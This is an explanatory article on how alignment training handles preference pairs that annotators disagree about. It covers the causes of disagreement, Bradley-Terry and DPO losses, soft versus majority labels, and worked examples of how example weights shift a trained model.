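# Should alignment training give ambiguous human judgments more weight or less?

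## What is an ambiguous judgment, and how does alignment training use one?

In alignment training, developers take a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and adjust its behaviour towards what people want. They show people, called annotators, a prompt with two possible responses, ask which is better, and train the model to favour the kind of response they prefer. A prompt with its two responses is called a preference pair. Annotators often disagree, so developers have to decide how much a disputed pair should count. Some machine learning methods give extra weight to difficult examples, while others treat disputed labels as noise and give them less.

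Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a former flatmate moved out owing two months' rent, and asks how to find the flatmate's new address. Response A explains the lawful routes, such as public registers and the small claims court. Response B declines to help locate a private individual. Ten careful annotators read both. Six prefer A, because someone with a real debt to collect deserves a useful answer and the information is public. Four prefer B, because a stalker could send the same message. All ten understand the request, and on a second reading none wants to change their vote.

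A pair is contested if annotators split on it, whatever the reason. A six-to-four count alone does not show why they split, and there are at least five possible reasons.

### Why annotators split

An annotation error is a label that the annotator would withdraw after checking it. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. The interviewees mostly described honest mistakes, such as those caused by tiredness or by judging the mood of a text from a few keywords, although a large literature deals with crowdworkers who game the task. Attentive annotators make errors too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of why annotators disagree about chatbot responses, gives the example of a user who wants an algorithm for finding a generator of a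 group of integers. One response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily vote for it.

Other disagreements arise because the prompt is underspecified. When a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database), one response in the same study describes itself in prose as robust and scalable, while the other prints a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings of the request. The annotators' instructions can also be underspecified. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety policy that prohibits "offensive language" without settling whether a teacher may quote it. In cases like these, supplying the missing information should reduce the disagreement.

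Disagreements over taste are harder to resolve. When two responses addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53, annotators disagreed about which they preferred. Wording the question more clearly would not settle the disagreement, though the outcome matters little.

Value conflicts matter more. In a value conflict, competent, attentive annotators understand the case but still disagree because they rank values differently, as in the flatmate vote. Zhang and colleagues found real examples in pairs of responses. In one pair, one response helps to design a video game about overthrowing the United States government and the other refuses. In another, one response lists acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically and the other says there are none. The line between value conflict and underspecification is blurred because, as Oesterling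 and colleagues point out, clarifying a vague policy often requires a moral choice. For example, anyone who tightens the rule that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" must decide whose understanding of those words to adopt.

Some annotators have no stable preference on the matter they are asked to judge, and the answer they give anyway is called a non-attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that on several issues people's answers to the same survey question at different times barely correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found them in ratings of chatbots. One annotator rated the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They distinguish non-attitudes from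 constructed preferences, which people form on the spot but which still carry some information about what those people care about. One annotator's scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model probably reflect a constructed preference, since the answer can look balanced on one reading and evasive on the next.

A tie is different from disagreement between annotators. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that annotators who all choose "tie" agree with each other that they have no preference.

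Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Annotator training and quality control reduce errors, better instructions reduce ambiguity, and a value conflict calls for deliberation about whose view to follow. Harvey and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that annotation managers often treat every low-agreement item as an error. Some then refuse to pay the annotators, which doesn't fix an unclear task.

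### From votes to a training signal

Developers collect comparisons because many requests have no correct answer to check a response against. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* adds that people can judge which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. An early interface for Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale that made annotators favor one response, while other interfaces allow a tie. In practice, almost everyone reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response, so much of the information about how strongly an annotator felt is lost before training starts.

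The usual bridge from votes to training is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score r and assumes that the chance of a vote for A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Here, that number is the difference between the two rewards, called the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88.

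A reward model is a neural network that learns such scores from preference pairs. Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a pair that A won, the reward model's loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

A margin of 2 in A's favour gives a loss of 0.13, and a margin of 2 in B's favour gives a loss of 2.13. After training the reward model, developers use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

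Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. For any reward function, the RLHF objective has a best possible language model, and one can run that relation backwards and read the reward off the language model's probabilities. The reward of a response is then β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio compares the response's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under a frozen reference copy, π₀. Because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

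loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its reference copy. The expression inside the outer brackets is again a reward margin, so a contested pair causes the same problem in both methods.

Both formulas assume that somebody has named a winner. With ten votes, developers have a choice, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as one between hard and soft labels. The more common practice is a hard label, typically the majority label: A has more votes, so A wins, and the training target is 1. A soft label keeps the share of the vote, so the target is 0.6. Writing m for the margin, the loss becomes

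loss = −0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log σ(−m)

This is smallest where σ(m) = 0.6, which means m = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

| | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the flatmate pair | 1 | 0.6 |
| Margin with the lowest loss | None: the loss falls as long as the margin grows | 0.41 |
| Loss at a margin of 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Loss at a margin of 3 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

The majority label discards the four dissenting votes, so training treats the pair the same as one that A won ten to nil. With the soft label, training treats a large margin as an error and reduces it. Entering the ten votes as separate training examples has the same effect, because their losses add up to ten times the soft-label loss. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a squared error instead of the logarithm, but it also aims to reproduce the observed vote shares rather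 than "denoising" them.

A soft label still records only how the votes split, not why. The target is 0.6 whether the four votes for B are careless slips or firm convictions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which converts the votes in the MultiPref dataset into soft labels, counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so a pair that everybody calls a tie receives 0.5, the same as a pair that splits evenly. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, avoids this problem by treating harm and agreement as separate axes, so readers can tell whether a middling average comes from generally moderate ratings or from two opposed camps.

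If DPO meets a target of 0.6 exactly, it multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is about 58 when β is 0.1. The target therefore does not mean that the trained chatbot will help in six conversations out of ten.

### More weight or less

The calculations above count every pair equally, but developers can also multiply a pair's loss by an example weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) calls reward models excellent candidates for weighting because preference data are noisy, come from many sources and often rely on judgments from other language models.

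The argument for giving difficult examples more weight is that a model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly. Its mistakes cluster near the boundaries between kinds of behaviour, such as helping and refusing, and the flatmate request is close to that boundary. Such requests may be rare in the data, and thousands of easy pairs can outweigh them. Ordinary training already emphasises difficult pairs to some extent. Rafailov and colleagues show that in DPO, a pair has more influence on the model the more badly the model misorders it, and in their experiments a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate. That adjustment depends on the model's error, not on how the annotators voted, and in the data itself, as Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO gives every pair equal weight. Methods such as the focal loss increase the emphasis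 on difficult examples by reducing the contribution of those the model already predicts confidently and correctly.

The case for less weight starts from a different assumption, that each pair has a right answer and annotators sometimes get it wrong. If so, a ten-to-nil vote is strong evidence and a six-to-four vote is weak evidence, and a model that trains hard on weak evidence will memorise mistakes. *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey of methods for handling disagreement, traces the idea to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed estimating a hidden true label for each item together with every annotator's error rate. Such a model attributes disagreement entirely to the unreliability of annotators, never to the item. Noise-robust training uses the same idea when it limits or corrects the influence of labels that may be wrong. The idea also influences preference datasets. According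 to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers filter out or downweight items with high disagreement, and the original release of HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset from NVIDIA, excluded them.

The two strategies might give the flatmate pair a weight of 2 or one half. With a majority label, training pushes the model towards A at either weight. Only changing the label would change the point at which that push stops.

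### Hard for the model, contested among people

The argument for giving ambiguous judgments more weight is about hard examples, and the argument for less weight is about contested ones, but people often confuse the two. A hard example is one that a particular model gets wrong or is unsure of, and it may stop being hard with more training. A contested example is one that annotators disagree about, and training the model doesn't change their disagreement.

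A pair of responses can be neither hard for the reward model nor contested among annotators. If a user asks for the capital of France, both the annotators and any competent reward model will rate "Paris" above "Lyon". A pair can also be hard without being contested. Lambert's lecture includes the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." A reward model that has learned to favour polished prose may give the higher score to the response with normal capital letters, while every annotator who reads the instruction will mark it down. Giving such a pair extra weight makes good sense, because the model has misranked it and the label is sound.

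*Bridging the Gap* (2025) gives an example of the reverse case, a text that is easy for the model but contested among people. The paper tested whether language models can predict how individual annotators will label offensive language. Three annotators gave the text one label and two gave it the other, but the model predicted the majority's label for all five. By the usual measure of accuracy the model made no mistake, so a method that looks for hard examples would skip this text.

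The flatmate pair is both hard and contested if the reward model's margin is close to zero. This combination seems to be common. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human annotators across a set of text-classification studies and found that the models disagreed with a human's label mainly on texts that the humans also disagreed about. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The studies did not use preference pairs, but if the pattern carries over, a rule that adds weight wherever a model errs will unintentionally add weight to many contested pairs.

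A model's confidence is a poor guide to which pairs annotators disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify these pairs by their small reward margins, but standard reward models did slightly worse than chance.

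## How often do annotators disagree, and why?

To measure disagreement, researchers need several people's votes on the same pair, but few preference datasets contain them. Xu and colleagues note that the major public datasets either used one annotator per pair or merged the votes into a single label. Zhang and colleagues published the individual votes behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with help from the datasets' creators.

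### Two datasets that kept the votes

MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four votes each. Its 189 annotators could call either response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people from a pool of roughly 1,000 American crowdworkers. They scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the two directly. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a person's two scores as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one.

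They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Many of these disagreements were mild, because the definition requires a strong preference on only one side. Of 500 MultiPref pairs held back for testing, 178 were diverging, but only 74 had strong preferences in both directions.

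Such percentages depend on how many people vote, because each extra voter might disagree. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two annotators that is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Their version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two votes, so on a five-point scale, votes at opposite ends count sixteen times as heavily as neighbouring ones. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

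Hiring experts does not eliminate disagreement. Each MultiPref pair received votes from two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two pools. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but on 9.2% of these the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. Some of this is luck, because when four voters split two against two, the sides match the two pools in two of the six possible arrangements. But a developer who had hired only one pool would have recorded all the pairs with opposite winners as unanimous.

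Jha did not find that the pools disagreed more often when two responses were about equally good. The pools' majority labels differed on 48% of pairs when the two models that wrote the responses were close in overall quality, and on 51% when they were far apart.

### What the disagreements were about

To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (a kappa of just under 0.6). A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

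| Source of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
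| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that annotators generally favour longer responses, but individuals often differ over how much detail they want. They also differ over technical depth. When a user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asked what it meant, one response went into the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and the other stayed simpler. Which is better depends on how much physics the reader knows.

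The figures for errors refer to mistakes in the chatbots' responses, such as invented facts, not to mistakes by annotators. Some annotators overlook these mistakes. Others notice them and still prefer the response, perhaps because the rest of it is so clear, and that is not an annotation error. Careless clicks can't be detected by reading the responses, and Zhang and colleagues worked from existing votes, so they could not ask the annotators whether they stood by them. The samples were also small. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 14% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

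Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. If that is roughly right, a developer who gives contested pairs less weight, treating them as noise, is mostly discounting judgments that aren't mistakes. But not all of these votes reflect firm convictions. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from 75 countries, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they rated.

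The taxonomy is just as much a problem for anyone who wants to give contested pairs more weight. Most of the extra weight would go to pairs on which people disagreed about length, layout or the meaning of a vague request. Only a little would go to requests like the flatmate one, even though the usual reason for adding weight is that contested pairs mark difficult boundaries, such as the one between helping and refusing.

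### Where the values are

The categories that involve refusals are the closest to value conflict. Annotators who disagree about whether a chatbot should help with a request, or whether it should lecture the user while declining, are often weighing helpfulness against caution or respect. But some refusals concern ability. In one case, a user typed a sum in a mixture of words, digits and odd capitals, and one response said the sum could not be evaluated. Annotators who disagreed about that response probably didn't do so because their values differed.

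Safety refusals appeared in 16% of the diverging pairs sampled from MultiPref and in none of those sampled from HelpSteer2. Diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref, so refusals account for about 6% of all its pairs. A likely reason for the difference is that MultiPref took some of its prompts from a dataset Anthropic had built to study harmful requests. The amount of value conflict in a preference dataset therefore depends heavily on which prompts its developers choose.

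To look for such conflict, OpenAI showed about 1,000 people from 19 countries prompts on sensitive subjects (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Participants ranked four responses to each prompt, then rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria participants favoured included stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A response can hardly do both, and clarifying the prompt would not settle which matters more.

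But even on subjects like these, people cared about more than values. Participants who were asked about universal basic income wanted figures from real pilot schemes and a short history of the idea. They also disagreed about whether the response should take a side. A single vote between two responses would combine all these considerations. OpenAI chose the prompts for their sensitivity, so the data cannot show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

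### What reward models learn from a split

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models reflect disagreement among annotators. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, using either the majority label or every vote as a separate example, which has the same effect as a soft label. On new pairs of responses, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher. A value of 0.5 would mean that the model scored both responses equally.

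| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators chose a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the models were as confident about the winner on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, and most confident where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less confident on diverging pairs. Training on all the votes lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount on every kind of pair. A soft label records how people split on one training pair, and in these experiments training on soft labels did not teach the models to recognise new pairs that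 would divide people. The models did become less confident on pairs that most annotators called a tie, so they could apparently detect when two responses differed little, but not when people would disagree about a large difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's scores can identify the diverging pairs. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random diverging pair above a random agreed pair for likely disagreement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Standard reward models trained on the majority label scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2 when a small reward margin was taken as the sign of disagreement. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

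Distributional reward models, which predict a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, did better. The best reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, a gain of about 0.16. Accuracy on MultiPref did not fall: the distributional model predicted annotators' choices 66.4% of the time, against 66.3% for the standard one. The text of the responses therefore contains at least some information about when annotators will disagree. But a detector that gets more than a third of such comparisons wrong is too weak to be the only basis for choosing which pairs should have a different weight.

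Language models that act as judges also fail to distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs they agree on. When Zhang and colleagues asked one to compare the MultiPref responses, it picked a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones. Where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer replaces human votes with such judgments, the data will no longer show the disagreement and will usually favor one side of it.

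The distributional models also helped to find prompts on which values are at stake. Zhang and colleagues used one to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how much people would probably disagree about the responses. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 produced a mixture of compliance and refusal, and another eight were unclear. Pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses made up only about 5% of all disagreements in both samples, so they were much more common among the prompts that the model predicted would be most divisive. WildBench's automated judge favored the complying response in all 21 cases.

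### When several answers are acceptable

When annotators must choose between two responses, those who find both acceptable may pick differently, creating a disagreement where none existed. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking 20 Malaysian participants to judge each response separately as acceptable or not. The 107 prompts came from topics that recur in Malaysian online discussion, including religion, language and labour, and each prompt had three responses and three raters.

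On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each approved by two or more of the three raters. A method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others. On one prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a pragmatic response about corporate practice, and two also accepted a response that explained the tension between national identity and business habits. Even a factual question can have two good answers. Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya, but some Malaysians would give 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

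However, the 79% figure mainly reflects how readily participants approved responses, and gives little evidence that they agreed about which ones deserved approval. Participants approved 65% of the responses they saw. If they had approved responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. When all three raters must approve, the observed figure falls to 21.5%, compared with about 18% under random approval. Chua and colleagues do offer some evidence against indiscriminate approval. Participants wrote reasons for their ratings, and those who approved more responses were no less likely to agree with the majority.

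The individual judgments are more informative. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one of the three responses. The study had only 20 participants, and the researchers chose the prompts for their local sensitivity, so this figure can't be generalized to all preference data. But it does suggest that most people would be content with either response in some contested pairs. Training the model hard towards one response in such a pair would be a mistake, even if that response had more votes.

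### Safety ratings from a hundred people

Three or four votes can't show whether a larger group would split evenly on a pair or whether one annotator was unusual. Some newer preference datasets have more annotators per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and two thirds of all its comparisons are in languages other than English. The largest annotator pools come from safety ratings, in which people judge one conversation at a time instead of comparing two responses.

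*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply in each conversation was safe. The first set has 990 conversations, each rated by about 60 to 70 people from India and the United States. The second has 350, and the same 123 Americans rated all of them. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

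Just over 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The scoring rule probably increased the disagreement, because each person answered 16 detailed questions and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

In-house safety experts in the study also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true on only 4%. Careless ratings cannot easily explain this imbalance, because random slips largely cancel out across a hundred raters. So the experts either applied a stricter standard or recognised dangers that most of the crowd missed. The first would be a difference in values or policy and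 the second a shared mistake by the majority, and the votes look the same in both cases.

In *PluriHarms*, annotators' ratings varied most for prompts of middling to fairly high harm, and they agreed more about clearly harmless ones. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, a question that could come from a researcher or from someone in danger. According to *PluriHarms*, much safety data leaves out such borderline prompts because its developers have concentrated on clear-cut cases.

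### Does background predict the split?

If disagreements follow age, sex or ethnicity, that would be evidence that they are more than noise, and developers could estimate how a group would vote from a few of its members. One DICES conversation seems to show this pattern. The user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 safe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. If all the raters had been White and had voted in similar proportions, the majority label would not have been "unsafe".

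Across all 1,340 conversations, the pattern is much weaker. Homan and colleagues fitted statistical models that allowed for differences between individual raters and between conversations, and found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone. Combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women, for example, were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe. But the model's general factors, which included the batch of conversations each person rated, explained 28.1% of the variation without such combinations and only 29.7% with them.

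*PluriHarms* found similar results. It recorded ten demographic facts about each participant and a range of psychological measures, including moral values and empathy. These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% including interactions between traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%. Some of this gap is inevitable, because the prompts were chosen to range from clearly harmless to unambiguously harmful. Even so, knowing an annotator's traits would help little in predicting how that person would rate a given prompt.

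A rater's earlier judgments predict their later ones better than demographic details do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual raters' judgments in six datasets. In different runs, they gave the model a rater's demographic details, examples of the rater's earlier judgments, or a short description of the rater's values that another language model had written from those examples. Demographic details helped little, except on political opinion questions, where party affiliation was highly informative. The examples helped most, and the descriptions preserved over 70% of the useful information in them.

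Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters in DICES into just two groups by their value descriptions and kept 60% of that information. Much of the disagreement about chatbot safety therefore seems to follow a stable pattern, which random errors would not produce. But the stable differences need not be moral ones, because a description based on someone's ratings may capture a habit, such as marking anything doubtful as unsafe, as well as what the person values. The evidence is also weakest for chat preferences, the kind of data that alignment training uses most. Only one of the six datasets, PRISM, included them, and its roughly 8,000 ratings were too few for a firm result.

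## What does an example's weight change in the trained model?

Suppose a developer gives the flatmate pair, on which judgments split six to four, three times the weight of other pairs. This may make the trained model favour response A more strongly, depending on the label, the loss function, how long training lasts and whether the model has to trade this pair off against others.

### A weight alone does not move the target

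Take a single pair in which a share q of the votes went to A, and let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model gives to A winning. With a soft label and an example weight w, the loss is

loss = −w [q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Training moves the margin m downhill on this loss, and the slope is

slope = w (p − q)

The slope is zero only where p = q, whatever w is. If the model currently gives A a probability of 0.8, the slope for the flatmate pair is 0.2 at a weight of 1 and 0.6 at a weight of 3. The heavier weight makes the model move faster, but in both cases it moves towards 0.6. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if only predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. Log loss has this property, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't remove it.

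The result holds only if every vote on a pair gets the same weight. Suppose the four annotators who preferred B were experts and the developer counted their votes double. A would then have six votes to B's eight, and the target would fall from 0.6 to 0.43. Weighting annotators therefore changes the label, though the code may look the same as for weighting pairs.

### Weights matter when pairs compete

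A real model can't always give each pair its own prediction. It has a limited number of parameters, and it treats requests that look alike in similar ways. In the extreme case, two pairs have to share one prediction. Imagine that annotators split 90-10 in favour of helping a tenant find a former landlord's office, and 50-50 on helping someone find a former partner's new home, and that the model can't tell the two requests apart. Training stops where the two slopes cancel:

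w₁(p − 0.9) + w₂(p − 0.5) = 0

The solution is the weighted average of the two vote shares, shown below with the weight of the 90-10 pair fixed at 1.

| Weight on the 50-50 pair | Calculation | Shared prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 / 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | (0.9 + 0.125) / 1.25 | 0.82 |
| 1 | (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | (0.9 + 1.5) / 4 | 0.60 |

Reducing the weight of the contested pair makes the model more accurate about the landlord and less accurate about the former partner. Tripling the weight has the opposite effect, and the model then treats a request that nine in ten people would help with as one that only slightly more than half would. No choice of weights gets both pairs right, because the model would have to learn to distinguish them.

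Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They show that DPO minimises a sum over all pairs. Each pair's term is its number of votes multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true vote share and the model's prediction, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If the model can match every vote share, every term is zero and the vote counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which pairs the model gets wrong. Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect on the sum as tripling its votes.

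Their example has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable parameter, which raises the first response's probability relative to the third and lowers the second's by the same factor. When all three comparisons are equally common, DPO correctly favours the second response. But annotators prefer the first response to the third by 73-27, and the model can only learn this by making the second, best response less likely. Once that comparison counts about 3.7 times as much as each of the others, the model ranks the first response above the second, and its average reward drops below its starting level. Every vote in the example comes from the true preferences, so a weight of 4 on one moderately contested pair is enough to reverse the ranking without any annotation errors.

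Researchers disagree about how often such competition occurs in large language models. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied the related problem of training on one mix of examples and using the model on another. They prove that if some setting of the model's parameters matches the truth, then for a wide class of problems no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor. Weighting is the best choice only in some cases where no setting matches. They argue that large modern models come close to having a setting that matches. Gopalan and colleagues disagree, because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) also notes that such mismatches occur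 in practice. The amount of competition probably varies from pair to pair. A model can easily separate a request for a poem from a request for an address, but the landlord and the former partner may be harder to tell apart if the user doesn't say who they are looking for.

Limited data creates a milder form of competition. If a population splits 60-40 in favour of A, ten randomly chosen annotators will tie or favour B 37% of the time. A model that generalises from similar pairs can partly correct this sampling error. Extra weight on the pair makes the model fit those ten votes more closely, including any sampling error in them.

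### With a majority label, extra weight teaches false certainty

Everything above assumes a soft label. With a majority label, the loss alone never stops the margin from growing. In practice, something else limits it, such as a penalty on large values or a cap on training time, and the example's weight then determines how large the margin becomes.

Suppose training adds a small penalty of 0.05 m² to the loss to discourage large margins. The model then settles where w(target − p) = 0.1 m, and its final probability for A is as follows.

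| Example weight | Majority label (target 1) | Soft label (target 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69% | 54% |
| 1 | 84% | 57% |
| 3 | 92% | 59% |

A larger weight moves the prediction closer to the true share of 60% with the soft label, but further from it with the majority label. A developer who triples the weight of contested pairs because they are informative, but keeps the majority label, will make the model most confident about the pairs on which people disagree most. Reducing the weight of the majority label helps in this example only because the penalty then pulls the prediction back towards 50%, which is close to the true share. At a weight of 0.01, the prediction for a 90-10 pair with a majority label would also be close to 50%, far from its true share of 90%.

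The usual checks can miss this false certainty. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, created an artificial dataset with two clear groups of points and a middle group that annotators would split 70-30. They trained a small network on the majority labels, then adjusted its confidence with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw scores by a constant. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the true 70-30 distribution. The correction made the network more confident, and most of the remaining error was in the middle group.

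The correction may not require many votes per example. On their image and language benchmarks, Tao and colleagues found that fitting it to one randomly chosen annotation per example worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution of votes. The variation in single votes averages out across examples, whereas majority labels err in the same direction every time. This result relied on the correction having few adjustable parameters. A large network that memorises a single vote on each pair will end up just as certain as one trained on majority labels.

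### Ignoring a pair is different from calling it a tie

A developer who doesn't want an evenly split pair to push the model either way might give it a weight of zero or a soft label of 0.5. With a weight of zero, the model's margin on the pair depends entirely on what the model learns from other pairs. With a label of 0.5, the slope is w(p − 0.5), so training pulls the margin toward zero from either side.

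Dropping contested pairs can leave a model with confident predictions about them. In the landlord example, when the contested request has a weight of zero, the model gives helping a probability of 0.90, based entirely on the landlord request. Labelling the contested pair a tie at full weight lowers the shared prediction to 0.70. With the same label, a model that could tell the requests apart would predict 0.50 for the contested one.

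In DPO, a margin of zero means that the trained model has the same odds between two responses as the reference model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that this is the ideal DPO result for an evenly split pair. A tied label therefore preserves whatever leaning the model had before alignment training, even though the label sounds neutral. If the reference model is nine times as likely to refuse as to help, a tied label teaches the trained model to keep that ratio.

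Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding near-ties to ordinary DPO training. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. For summarisation, the near-ties were the pairs that a DPO model had scored with the smallest margins. In both tasks, adding near-ties lowered the quality of the model's output and kept the model closer to its reference copy. The second effect was stronger in translation, where near-ties made up half the data, than in summarisation, where they made up about an eighth.

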